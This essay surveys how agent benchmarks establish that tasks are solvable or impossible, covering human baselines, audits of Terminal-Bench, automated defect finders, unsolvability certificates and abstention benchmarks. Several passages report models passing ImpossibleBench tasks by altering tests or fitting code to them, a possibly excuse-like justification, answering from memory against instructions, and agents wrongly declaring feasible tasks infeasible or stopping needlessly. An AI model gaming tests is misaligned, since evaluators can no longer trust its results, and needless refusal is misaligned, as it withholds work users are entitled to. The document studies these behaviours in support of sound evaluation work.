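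On its own, a rule like this can let an unfair task through. If ten people try the two-door task and each picks a door at random, there is a 99% chance that at least two will find the prize. The Foundation guards against luck with a separate test in which a program plays at random. Random play must not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries, except on introductory levels, which are easy by design. Players can also restart a level, so a wrong guess does not end the game.

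A person's success is harder to repeat than a script's, but a recording of it can be replayed with the same result if the environment is deterministic. The Foundation replays winning runs to check its software, and has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human play. Such a recording has the strengths of both kinds of evidence, because a person found the solution without inside knowledge and a computer can rerun it after every change.

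### Comparing the conditions

Human success is good evidence about an agent's chances only if the agent works under similar conditions. The main differences in *ARC-AGI-3* are these:

| Condition | People | Agents on the official leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30 | Five times the human baseline number of actions on each level |
| Instructions | None about the particular game | A short prompt to play the game and win |
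| Interface | The game on a computer at a test centre | The grid, sent through a programming interface |
| Tools | None | None from the evaluators |
| Preparation | Members of the public, new to the game | General models, without software designed for these games |
| Reward | $5 per game solved, on top of a fee of at least $115 | None |

The agent's limit is generous by human standards. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the median person among those who completed it, so at least half of them used no more than a fifth of the actions an agent may use. Because these counts include all their exploration, they show that a level can be both explored and completed within the budget, which BABA-Bench's supplied routes don't show.

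The interface is harder to compare. No leading model scored above 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, which could mean that models were unable to make sense of the grid. The best evidence against this is a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had built for such games. The grid must therefore contain enough information for a model to win that game. In another game the model scored 0% both with and without the software, so the question remains open for that game. People may also fail a task because they struggle with the controls. In the tests for the Foundation's previous benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the 407 participants first completed a tutorial on the interface.

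METR matched the conditions more closely in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), at least for the tasks it took from HCAST, a collection of software problems. The people who attempted these tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they worked in the same environment as the agents. METR paid them bonuses for success and speed, and recorded their screens and voices to detect cheating. Their success shows that someone with the right training can do a task, though not that a member of the public could. These tasks are meant to require expertise.

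METR used these attempts mainly to measure how long tasks take, not to prove that they can be solved. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and averaged their times. This isn't a success rate, because METR also discarded attempts for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. For tasks that nobody completed successfully, METR estimated the time by hand. Such an estimate is a judgement about difficulty, not evidence that the task can be solved. That evidence has to come from a reference solution or a successful agent.

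In OSWorld, people and agents could get different results from the same website. Some sites blocked agents because they detected automated browsing, or showed a CAPTCHA. A human expert who booked a car on such a site showed that the task could be solved from an ordinary computer, but an agent blocked at the first page still couldn't complete it. XLANG Lab routed some traffic through other addresses and replaced the most heavily protected sites with similar ones.

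XLANG Lab still compares agents on the repaired benchmark with a human success rate of about 72%, which the original study measured on the tasks before they were repaired. Like the human results for BreakingWeb, this rate is an average, so it doesn't show which tasks nobody solved.

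## What can be concluded when no agent solves a task?

When no agent solves a task, the task may be too hard for current agents or it may be broken, and an evaluator needs evidence beyond the zero scores to tell which. Unsolved tasks attract the most attention, because they seem to mark the limits of what AI systems can do.

### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* gathers this evidence for Terminal-Bench 3. The researchers, who include the reviewer Bercovich, examined the benchmark's production record, which covers both the tasks that contributors proposed and those that reviewers accepted. The record contains 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, which cost $105,933. In 21,219 runs, or about 33 per task, an agent made an ordinary attempt. In another 4,668, the agent was told to pass by any available route. The rest were 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309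 empty runs.

For 125 of the 639 tasks, no agent achieved a legitimate pass. The researchers checked the following conditions in order and labelled each task according to the first one it met.

| Label | Condition | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure-limited | Infrastructure faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | An agent can pass only by defeating the grader | 4 |
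| Certified-unsolved | At least one reference run exists, and every recorded one passes | 78 |
| Uncertified | None of the above | 21 |

The researchers applied the exploit label only when something that defeated the intended check was still in place during grading. Opening the grader's files did not qualify, nor did tampering with them and then undoing the change.

The zero scores on 78 tasks, or 62%, therefore remain possible evidence about agents' abilities. The other 47 tasks are not all impossible. A reference solution may fail through its own mistake, and an infrastructure fault may disappear when someone runs the task on another computer. These shares don't describe the published benchmark, because the record includes many tasks that reviewers rejected. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks, and the best model passed about 34% of its runs.

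### Two scores of zero

Agents attempted a task called iron-codex 33 times and never passed. Its reference solution passes, and infrastructure faults do not explain most of the failures. The attempts were also long, with the median failed attempt producing 275,373 tokens. Among the harder tasks that agents did solve, the shortest successful run produced a median of 24,829 tokens.

Agents attempted another task, pipeline-tied-weights, 18 times, and every attempt ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done substantial work. A trivial task would have had the same result, so these failures are not evidence about the agents. A leaderboard shows 0% for both tasks, but only iron-codex qualifies as certified-unsolved.

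Even 33 failures do not show that an agent's chance of success is zero. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, all 33 would fail about 18% of the time. The audit selected the 125 tasks because no agent had passed them, so some may have been included partly through bad luck, and agents could pass them with more attempts.

### How strong is the certificate?

The number of certified tasks depends on how much evidence the evaluator requires. Each row of this table adds one requirement to those above it.

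| Requirement | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| No legitimate pass by an agent | 125 |
| At least one reference run passed | 85 |
| Infrastructure faults caused fewer than half of the failures | 79 |
| No strict evidence of an exploit | 78 |
| At least two reference runs | 25 |

The first requirement on the reference solution removes 40 tasks. Comparing the two tables shows that these are the 14 tasks with broken references, five of the tasks with infrastructure faults or exploits, and all 21 uncertified tasks. A task with a failed reference run would count as broken, so the uncertified tasks seem to have no usable reference run. Running their 21 existing solutions might be enough to settle most of them.

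The last requirement removes 53 tasks whose reference solution had run only once. One run is enough if the environment is deterministic, but if the environment is random, one run is compatible with almost any failure rate. The two runs required in the strictest row are not much better, and both repeat the same author's solution. The researchers note that independently written solutions would strengthen the certification.

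They also define "certified-unsolved" narrowly. It means that, in one particular set-up, the author's solution passed, every agent failed, infrastructure faults did not dominate, and no strict evidence of an exploit turned up. It does not mean that the task is intrinsically hard, that the grader accepts every correct solution, or that the agents failed at the step that was supposed to be difficult. For example, an agent may use up its run installing software and never reach the intended problem.

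A task can get this label without being solvable in the strict sense. The delivery-charge task with the missing price list would meet every condition for the label, because its reference solution already contains the right charge and agents have no way of knowing it.

The labels are also uncertain. A panel of automatic judges reviewed 53 disputed runs and was unanimous on 48, but its majority verdict matched the researchers' hand labels on only 41. If both figures cover the same 53 runs, the panel disagreed with the hand labels on 12 runs and was divided on only five, so it was unanimous on at least seven of those 12. Agreement among automatic judges is therefore a poor substitute for checking their verdicts against human labels.

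Other checks were more reassuring. A deliberate attempt to overturn twelve selected labels changed none of them, and moving the 50% threshold for infrastructure faults to nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks. The researchers did not have domain experts review every task again.

### Low scores that are not zero

The production record also shows that a low pass rate is a poor guide to the cause of failure. Reviewers closed 555 proposals without accepting them, and a language model assigned each one a main reason based on the review discussion. The average pass rates for some of these reasons were:

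| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Grader open to cheating | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent from run to run | 18% |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 17% |
| Grader too closely tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Pass rates separate easy tasks from the rest, but an ambiguous or broken task can have the same pass rate as a difficult, well-made one. Tasks whose graders can be cheated often have fairly high pass rates, so a reviewer who checked only low-scoring tasks would miss them.

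For tasks that agents have solved, the length of the successful runs gives some indication of difficulty. The researchers compared the shortest successful run on each of 217 tasks that agents rarely passed and 129 that they passed more often. If one task is drawn at random from each group, the rarely passed task has the longer run 75% of the time. This measure is unavailable for a task that no agent has solved, because it has no successful runs.

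Careful review before release does not remove every defect. Tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0 went through expert review, reference runs, ordinary agent runs and attempts to cheat. Even so, the next version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, fixed 19 tasks with unreliable behaviour or faulty specifications and removed eight others, two of them for unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also set the time limit for every task to eight hours, and the leading models then rarely ran out of time.

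The longer limit matters because the audit's rule doesn't test whether a time limit is long enough for an agent to find the solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark, had hit the time limit.

### Can the scores reveal a broken task?

Auditing 125 tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to find defects automatically. The easiest method uses only a benchmark's existing scores. If a question is sound, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should be more likely to get it right, so a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is suspect.

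Suppose five models score between 30% and 70% on the rest of a benchmark, and consider their results on three further questions.

| | 30% model | 40% model | 50% model | 60% model | 70% model | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.87 |
| Question B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | −0.87 |
| Question C | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Undefined |

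Question A behaves as expected. Question B should be reviewed, since its answer key may be wrong and the stronger models may be giving the right answer.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, develop this method from educational testing. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If that score captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, then the chance that a model with ability *θ* passes a question of difficulty *z* is

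P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(*z* − *θ*)).

This chance rises with ability for every question. Across models, results on any two questions should therefore be uncorrelated or positively correlated, and results on each question should correlate positively with the total score. If a correlation is clearly negative, either a question is faulty or one of the assumptions is wrong.

One faulty question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote prices in the same style as the question failed. The safety benchmark AIR-Bench contains a prompt in slang that asks for an offensive stereotype of a woman, whom it calls a "bird". Models that took the word literally and wrote about an actual bird scored higher than those that understood the request.

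Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then reviewed the 50 questions in each benchmark that the method ranked most suspicious. In the benchmark where the method worked best, they found flaws in 84% of these questions. This is a good result for a calculation that takes about a minute, but it doesn't measure what share of all faulty questions the method finds.

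The method works better with more models from more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Testing that many is difficult on an agent benchmark, where each run can take hours. Buchanan and colleagues, for example, compared 19 agents. A negative correlation can also be a false alarm if a sound task needs a skill that the other tasks hardly use and that models with high overall scores lack.

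None of this helps with Question C, which every model failed. A correlation measures whether two quantities vary together, but the results on Question C do not vary, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Correlating Question C with other individual questions fails for the same reason.

Fitting the formula above also can't show whether a question that every model fails is impossible or only slightly too hard for the best model tested. The best-fitting difficulty is infinite in both cases, because the predicted chance of failure gets closer to 100% for every model as the difficulty *z* increases. Adding more models changes this only if one of them passes.

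The same limit applies to a whole benchmark. Let *u* be the share of impossible tasks and *h* the chance that a sound task defeats every agent tested. If nobody passes an impossible task, the share of all-fail tasks is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*.

In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, no agent solved 125 of the 639 tasks (19.6%). This could mean that all 125 were solvable but too hard for every agent, or that all 125 were impossible. An evaluator has to examine the tasks to choose between these explanations.

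### Using models to audit tasks

Language models can do some of this examination. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grader and the description of the environment, and asks it to look for contradictions among them. The system can also give the model programs that agents wrote while attempting the task.

BenchGuard was first applied to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of review, including review by nine subject experts. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects that BenchGuard reported, some of which made tasks unsolvable. This is strong evidence that expert review misses serious faults. The result does not show how many defects BenchGuard missed, because all 12 came from its own reports.

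BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together exactly matched 20 of these (83.3%), while the best single model matched 13 (54.2%). The audit cost less than $15, but the five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, so an expert using all five models would have to read nearly eight per task.

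Some findings that did not match the experts' revisions were still correct. In one task, the instruction is about all genes that differ significantly in activity, but the reference solution first discards two samples that do not appear in the instruction. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not revised it. An agent that followed the instruction would keep the samples and might get a different answer. Tu and colleagues suggest that task authors become so used to their own solutions that choices like this seem obvious.

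Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their agent, Auto Benchmark Audit, inspects a task's files with ordinary command-line tools. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major issues in 8,819 (25.7%) and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding, 20.6% in benchmarks for agents and tool use, and 42.2% in safety.

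These are the auditor's unconfirmed reports. When people checked 56 of the reported major issues, they found 73% of the reports fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If 73% of the flagged tasks had a real major issue, the rate across all tasks would be about 19% rather than 25.7%. But the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and the auditor may be more or less accurate on the other 156.

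A major issue also need not make a task impossible. The researchers define a major issue as one that does, but their possible faults include graders that accept wrong answers, which make a task easier to pass. The 25.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tasks have no solution, though it roughly indicates how many need attention.

The auditor also misses defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 issues in its tasks. With access to logs of agents' attempts, the auditor found 14 of these exactly and another three in part. It also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks that OpenAI had already published as examples of unfair tests, without reading OpenAI's post, searching the web or looking at the projects' histories.

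Across several benchmarks, only about 53% of the major issues that the auditor found with logs also counted as major when it read the task files alone. Wang and colleagues treat this overlap as support for audits without logs, but it also means that an auditor without logs may miss or underrate nearly half of the major issues it would report with them.

### Flagging a task and finding the cause

An auditor can be right that a task is broken but wrong about why. Suppose the reference solution for the train-booking task contains an outdated fare, and an auditor flags the task because the instruction doesn't define "cheapest". The task is defective, so the auditor gets credit for finding it. But a maintainer who rewrites the instruction will leave the outdated fare in place, and agents will still fail.

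*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* measures this difference with Task Verification Bench. The researchers collected defects that benchmark creators had acknowledged in later updates, and gave auditors the original versions of the tasks. GPT-5.4 identified the right cause for 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the set of tasks. An auditor's apparent success rate is up to 54 percentage points higher if it gets credit just for calling a defective task defective.

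An auditor that called every task broken would catch all the defective ones without understanding any of them. Naming the cause is harder because there are many possible causes, and several can produce the same failure. For example, a grader could report a missing file because the instruction was unclear, the grader checked the wrong path, or the agent made a mistake.

Buchanan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which led to repairs in 28 of its 89 tasks. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Cheaper models agreed fairly well on whether a task needed attention, with values between 0.55 and 0.77. Agreement was as low as 0.21 on whether an outside change, such as a new software version, had broken the task. Two stronger coding agents agreed more closely, reaching 0.80 on the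 main category of defect.

Their workflow flagged 35 tasks, and maintainers eventually repaired 20 of them (57.1%). The maintainers also repaired eight tasks that the workflow had missed, so it caught 71.4% of all repaired tasks. These figures probably overstate the workflow's accuracy, because its findings helped the maintainers decide what to repair. A workflow with this record can shorten the list of tasks for people to inspect, but its flags alone are not enough reason to delete or rewrite a task.

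Auditors can also be biased toward blaming either the solution or the task. In the Task Verification Bench experiments, when GPT-5.4 could run its own solution through a benchmark's harness, it tended to blame its own code for failures that the benchmark had caused. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang found the opposite bias in weaker models, which excused agents' failures by making up plausible reasons to blame the task. Their best system, which investigated failures by running code and tests, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people.

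All-fail tasks are probably harder to diagnose than the failures in such studies. Truong and colleagues note that a model identifies faulty questions well when leading models already answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly, because a wrong answer key then stands out. On an all-fail task, the auditor may be unable to solve the task and has no successful attempt to compare with the failures. The auditor therefore depends heavily on the reference solution, which may contain the fault.

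### Confirming a suspected defect

Some questions about a task can be settled only by running it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a task in OSWorld that involves the computer's battery percentage. The instruction looks reasonable, but the task was impossible because the system folder that should contain the battery's details was empty. One command in the running environment reveals this. The same study describes a genuine failure by an agent in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software. The agent clicked the same button 27 times although the page kept showing "No Results".

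Buchanan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about changes in outside software and websites. Models could not reliably recognise these changes from a task's files, so the researchers reran the reference solution instead. If the solution no longer passes, something has changed, but someone still has to find out what.

An auditor who suspects a fault in the grader can test for it by submitting a solution designed to expose it. Zhang and colleagues did this for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark where the best agents score below 1% on the hardest level. They audited 82 tasks and confirmed at least one defect in 27 of them by running a solution through the real grader. Across the six benchmarks in their study, most confirmed defects were graders that accepted bad work. Accepting bad work cannot cause agents to fail, so a defect found in a task that no agent solves may not be the reason they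 fail it.

Some faults are in a benchmark's tools, which auditors seldom check. In MedAgentBench, agents work with simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* that three published schemes for auditing benchmarks, including those of BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit, have no category for this kind of fault.

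MedAgentBench's grader checks the agent's request rather than the record, so agents can still pass. A grader that checked the record would fail every agent, even though each had received confirmation that it succeeded. Bellibatlu and colleagues built a program that compares what tools are supposed to do with what they actually do, but it missed most of the defects they planted to test it, usually because none of its trial calls triggered the fault.

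When the evidence fits several causes and no further test is possible, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the failure as unresolved, along with the observation that would identify the cause. If further tests are possible, it suggests changing one thing at a time, such as the agent, harness or environment, and checking whether the failure persists. For pipeline-tied-weights, the first step would be to repeat the 18 attempts on working infrastructure.

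## How are deliberately impossible tasks validated?

Some designers deliberately include impossible tasks in a benchmark to see whether an agent reports the obstacle, asks the user for a decision or pretends to have succeeded. Proving that a task is impossible is harder than proving that it can be solved, because the designer has to rule out every sequence of actions the agent could try instead of finding one that works. Failed attempts don't prove that a task is impossible, however many there are. For example, iron-codex has a working solution despite its 33 failures.

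### A set of states with no way out

Researchers in automated planning faced the same problem with their own software. If a planning program finds a plan, a separate program can check it, but there was no way to check a report that no plan existed. To discourage guessing, one competition for proving tasks unsolvable had a rule to disqualify any program from a whole group of tasks for falsely reporting one of them unsolvable.

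Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, introduced a certificate that an independent program can check. In its basic form, it is a set of states with three properties:

- The set contains the starting state.
- It contains no goal state.
- Every action available in one of its states leads to a state that is also in the set.

A certificate of unsolvability is a set of states that includes the starting state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. An agent that starts inside the set therefore never reaches the goal. Every unsolvable task has a certificate, because the set of all states the agent can reach meets these conditions. A solvable task cannot have one, because its solution would lead from the starting state to a goal state outside the set.

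Suppose an agent has to get a contract out of a locked cabinet, and the only key is inside. It has four kinds of action:

- Unlock the cabinet, which requires holding the key.
- Take the key, which requires the cabinet to be unlocked.
- Take the contract, which also requires the cabinet to be unlocked.
- Switch any of the room's 20 lamps on or off.

Suppose an agent must get a contract out of a locked cabinet, but the key is locked inside with it. The agent can also switch lamps on and off, which alone creates more than a million possible states. In all of them, the cabinet is locked with the key and the contract inside. This is true at the start, and no action can change it, because the agent cannot unlock the cabinet without the key or take anything from it while it is locked, and the lamps don't affect it. The agent can therefore never hold the contract, so the task is impossible. To prove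 this, the checker has to examine each action once, not each of the million states.

When forward chaining fails to reach the goal, it also yields a certificate that the task is impossible. In the broken version of the inhaler task, the certificate is the set of states in which the agent knows nothing beyond the patient number, the order number and the invoice, because no action leads out of that set.

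A certificate with a short description can be hard to find, as the complexity of planning suggests. Eriksson and colleagues modified an existing planner to produce certificates and found the extra computation tolerable.

A similar argument can prove that a task is impossible within its budget. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) adds the cost so far to each state and certifies that no plan costs less than a given amount. In the train errand, the booking form has 34 fields and the budget is 30 actions. The agent starts with no fields filled in and no actions used, and each action fills in at most one field, so in every state it can reach, it has filled in no more fields than it has used actions. Completing the form therefore takes at least 34 actions, which exceeds the budget. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*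 (2025) extends certification to planning problems that involve time.

### One more tool

A certificate covers only the actions in the task's description. If the agent can also email a locksmith, who comes and unlocks the cabinet, this action leads out of the set, and the agent can then take the contract. Adding this tool makes the task possible without changing its starting state or goal.

An incomplete description therefore does more harm here than in an ordinary task, where omitting a tool can at worst lead the designer to discard a sound task. If the description of an impossible task omits a tool, the task may be solvable despite its label, and there is no reference solution to replay that would expose the mistake. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "trust gap" in logic software. A solver's proof guarantees that its answer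 is correct for the input it received, but not that this input matches the problem the user wrote. The paper's program proves that its translation of the user's problem is correct. A benchmark designer would still have to show that the original description matches the running software.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured how often tasks labelled impossible can in fact be solved. They ran three models on tasks from four existing benchmarks, identified the tools that every successful run of a task used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 supposedly impossible tasks. The method assumes that the removed tools are indispensable, but another agent might solve a task without them.

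Two annotators checked 283 of the 1,036 tasks and confirmed 268 as impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the removed tool's job. In one of these, the researchers had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the user's request contained the information that the removed tool would have looked up. If the error rate is the same across all the tasks, about 55 of them can be solved. The researchers used only benchmarks with a fixed list of tools, because an agent that can find new tools may be able to replace the removed one.

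An agent can also get around a missing tool by answering from memory, which the instructions prohibited. Cheng and colleagues report that the nine models correctly completed between 223 and 678 of the impossible tasks. These counts probably include wrong answers, because they match the number of tasks on which each model failed to stop. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any required tools.

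### Feasible, infeasible or unclear

In NFTBench, the benchmark of blockchain transactions by Wang and colleagues, a task is infeasible if no transactions can achieve the goal within the agent's limits. The agent can sign only for its permitted accounts, use only the contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) it knows about, and spend no more than its budget.

In one pair of tasks, Alice asks the agent to put token 7 into the account attached to token 9, and to leave her in control of both. If she owns token 9, the agent can do this. If Dave owns it, the task is infeasible, because Dave would gain control of token 7. But if the agent could also sign for Dave, it could make the task feasible by first transferring token 9 to Alice.

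A third kind of task requires the agent to ask the user a question. Alice asks the agent to let Bob use a token for three days, but Dave is already renting it. The agent can overwrite Dave's rental, so the task is possible, but Alice should decide whether to do so. Agents sometimes confuse such tasks with impossible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash had to rent five of Alice's eight units of an item to Bob, and found that six were already in another rental. It had read that the owner could end that rental early and should have asked whether to do so, but it declared the task infeasible.

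Each feasible task has a reference solution that the grader accepts. The same check can't confirm that a task is infeasible, because the reference run just declares the task infeasible, and the grader would accept this even if the label were wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore require evidence from the blockchain, such as a locked account. This evidence can show that one route is blocked without ruling out others, so they also had people review all 213 test tasks and look for other correct endings. The reviewers raised concerns about 54 tasks, but no label changed.

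Two of the disputes were about what "leave" meant in an instruction to cancel some permissions and leave a collection's transfers locked. The reference solution lifts the lock, cancels the permissions and restores the lock. A reader who takes "leave" to mean that the lock must stay on throughout could reasonably call the task impossible. One of the benchmark's designers decided that the lock only had to be in place at the end, and kept the task labeled feasible.

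The table shows how often six of the 15 models succeeded on each kind of task, and how often they stopped or asked a question when they should have carried out the request.

| Model | Feasible (110 tasks) | Infeasible (90 tasks) | Question needed (13 tasks) | Stopped or asked on a feasible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 99% | 11 of 13 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 93% | 11 of 13 | 4% |
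| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 93% | 96% | 6 of 13 | 3% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 Flash | 89% | 89% | 3 of 13 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 56% | 7 of 13 | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 30% | 29% | 7 of 13 | 52% |

The best models recognised infeasible tasks at least as reliably as they completed feasible ones. Asking was harder for most models, though 13 tasks are too few for precise comparisons. gpt-oss-120b did better on infeasible tasks than on feasible ones, but it also stopped or asked on nearly half of the feasible tasks (last column), so some of its successes may reflect a general tendency to stop.

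An agent that declared every task infeasible would pass 42% of the 213 tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore give the three kinds of task equal weight, so an agent that always ends the same way can score at most one third.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Each of its 263 pairs contains one task that the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version that it should decline or query. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. The researchers test the label on the altered version by having a language model search for counterexamples. This can expose a wrong label, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove the label is right, just as an agent's failed attempt doesn't prove a task is impossible. In some altered versions, the agent could take the action, but the stakes are too high to do so without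 checking. Only human judgement can support a label like that. Three annotators each rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Impossibility is much simpler to prove for programming tasks, because a contradiction between the description and the tests rules out every solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming exercises, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For example, if the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers but a test requires it to reject 7, no program can satisfy both.

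Each task has two versions. One changes the expected answer in a single test. The other keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. The agent can see the tests, but it is instructed to prioritize the task description over them and not to modify them. Passing therefore means that the agent violated its instructions, so the ideal score is zero.

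This argument works only if the description determines the right answer. If the description is vague, as many in SWE-bench are, the altered test may require something the description allows. Zhong and colleagues ran the developers' original repair and an empty one against each altered SWE-bench task, and removed the alteration if either passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the alterations with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. The check tries only two of the many possible programs, and the researchers could not run it on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

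OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer. Models passed by altering the tests or fitting their programs to them. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks and found pass rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

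A pass shows that the result breaks the instructions, but not that the model meant to break them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified its change by saying it was needed for compatibility with older software. The researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse.

### Do agents give up on hard tasks?

An agent that expects some tasks to be impossible may give up on those that are merely hard. Suppose a benchmark awards one point for solving a possible task and one for correctly declaring a task impossible. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's view, that the task is impossible, and *r* its chance of solving the task if it is possible. Continuing earns (1 − *q*)*r* points on average and giving up earns *q*, so giving up pays better when

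*q* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

For an easy task with *r* at 90%, the agent should give up only if *q* is above 47%. For a hard task with *r* at 20%, the threshold is 17%. If the designer announces that a third of the tasks are impossible, an agent that knows nothing else about a task does best to give up whenever *r* is below 50%. Deducting a point for each false declaration raises the threshold for the hard task from 17% to 55%.

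Zhong and colleagues tested letting models stop and flag a task for human attention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell relatively little.

One study compared four sets of instructions on LiveCodeBench. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict, so passing under those instructions is weak evidence of disobedience. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. GPT-5 passed 92% of the contradictory tasks under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, while scores on the ordinary tasks showed no statistically significant difference.

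These results are encouraging, but the contradictions were in files that the model could read. Agents have more difficulty telling whether a task is impossible or just beyond their own ability when nothing in the environment settles the question. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash handled 92% of the tasks it should carry out and 44% of those it should decline, while Claude Opus 4.7 handled 77% and 79%. Across models and types of task, better results on tasks to carry out were weakly correlated with worse results on tasks to decline. This correlation doesn't show that warning agents about impossible tasks makes them give up.

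Designers still have to tell agents that reporting an obstacle is an acceptable outcome. Otherwise, an agent that correctly recognises an impossible task has no way to pass, as in the river-crossing experiment. Designers don't have to reveal how many tasks are impossible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses ImpossibleBench problems, tells agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they cannot complete a task as specified. A grader can then compare the obstacle the agent names with the one the designer created. To measure how often this option leads agents to give up on tasks they could solve, designers can run the same solvable tasks with and without it. They can include some tasks that the agent solves only occasionally, since it is most likely to abandon those.

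## If a task is solvable, is every failure the agent's?

A working solution shows that success was possible, but an agent can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability the task tests. It may run out of actions while searching, write a sensible move in a format the harness can't read, lose its connection to the model, or not try. Evaluators can check for most of these by changing one condition and rerunning the task.

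### Calculating the shortest solution

A budget has to cover at least the shortest solution, but designers seldom know how long that is. A reference solution may include unnecessary steps, and forward chaining finds a solution without showing that it is the shortest. The tasks in the benchmark *DetourBench* (2026) are small enough for a program to calculate the exact minimum. In each of its 25 main tasks, the agent works through linked records, such as medical notes, bank files or freight schedules, until it can make the right decision.

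The designers describe each task as a finite transition system. A state is

*s* = (*V*, *K*, *z*),

where *V* is the set of records the agent has opened, *K* is the set of credentials it has obtained, and *z* records whether the run is still active, has succeeded or has ended in a wrong decision. Each action has prerequisites, such as records the agent must already have opened. Opening a record can reveal new actions but never removes old ones, and the agent can use anything it has found without retracing its steps. Every call costs one action, even if it is invalid or repeats an earlier one.

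A breadth-first search, like the one that checks Turn On Lights, then finds the minimum number of actions, *L*. It lists the states the agent could reach in one action, then in two, and so on, until a list includes a success.

The program also keeps the sequence of actions that led there and replays it as a check. The largest search covered 13,541 states and took about a quarter of a second.

Agents get a budget of 1.5 × *L* actions, rounded up, so a task with a minimum of 12 actions has a limit of 18. If a run ends without a final decision, the program searches again from the state the agent had reached to find the residual work, which is the smallest number of further actions that would have led to success. A wrong final decision has no residual work, because the agent can't take it back.

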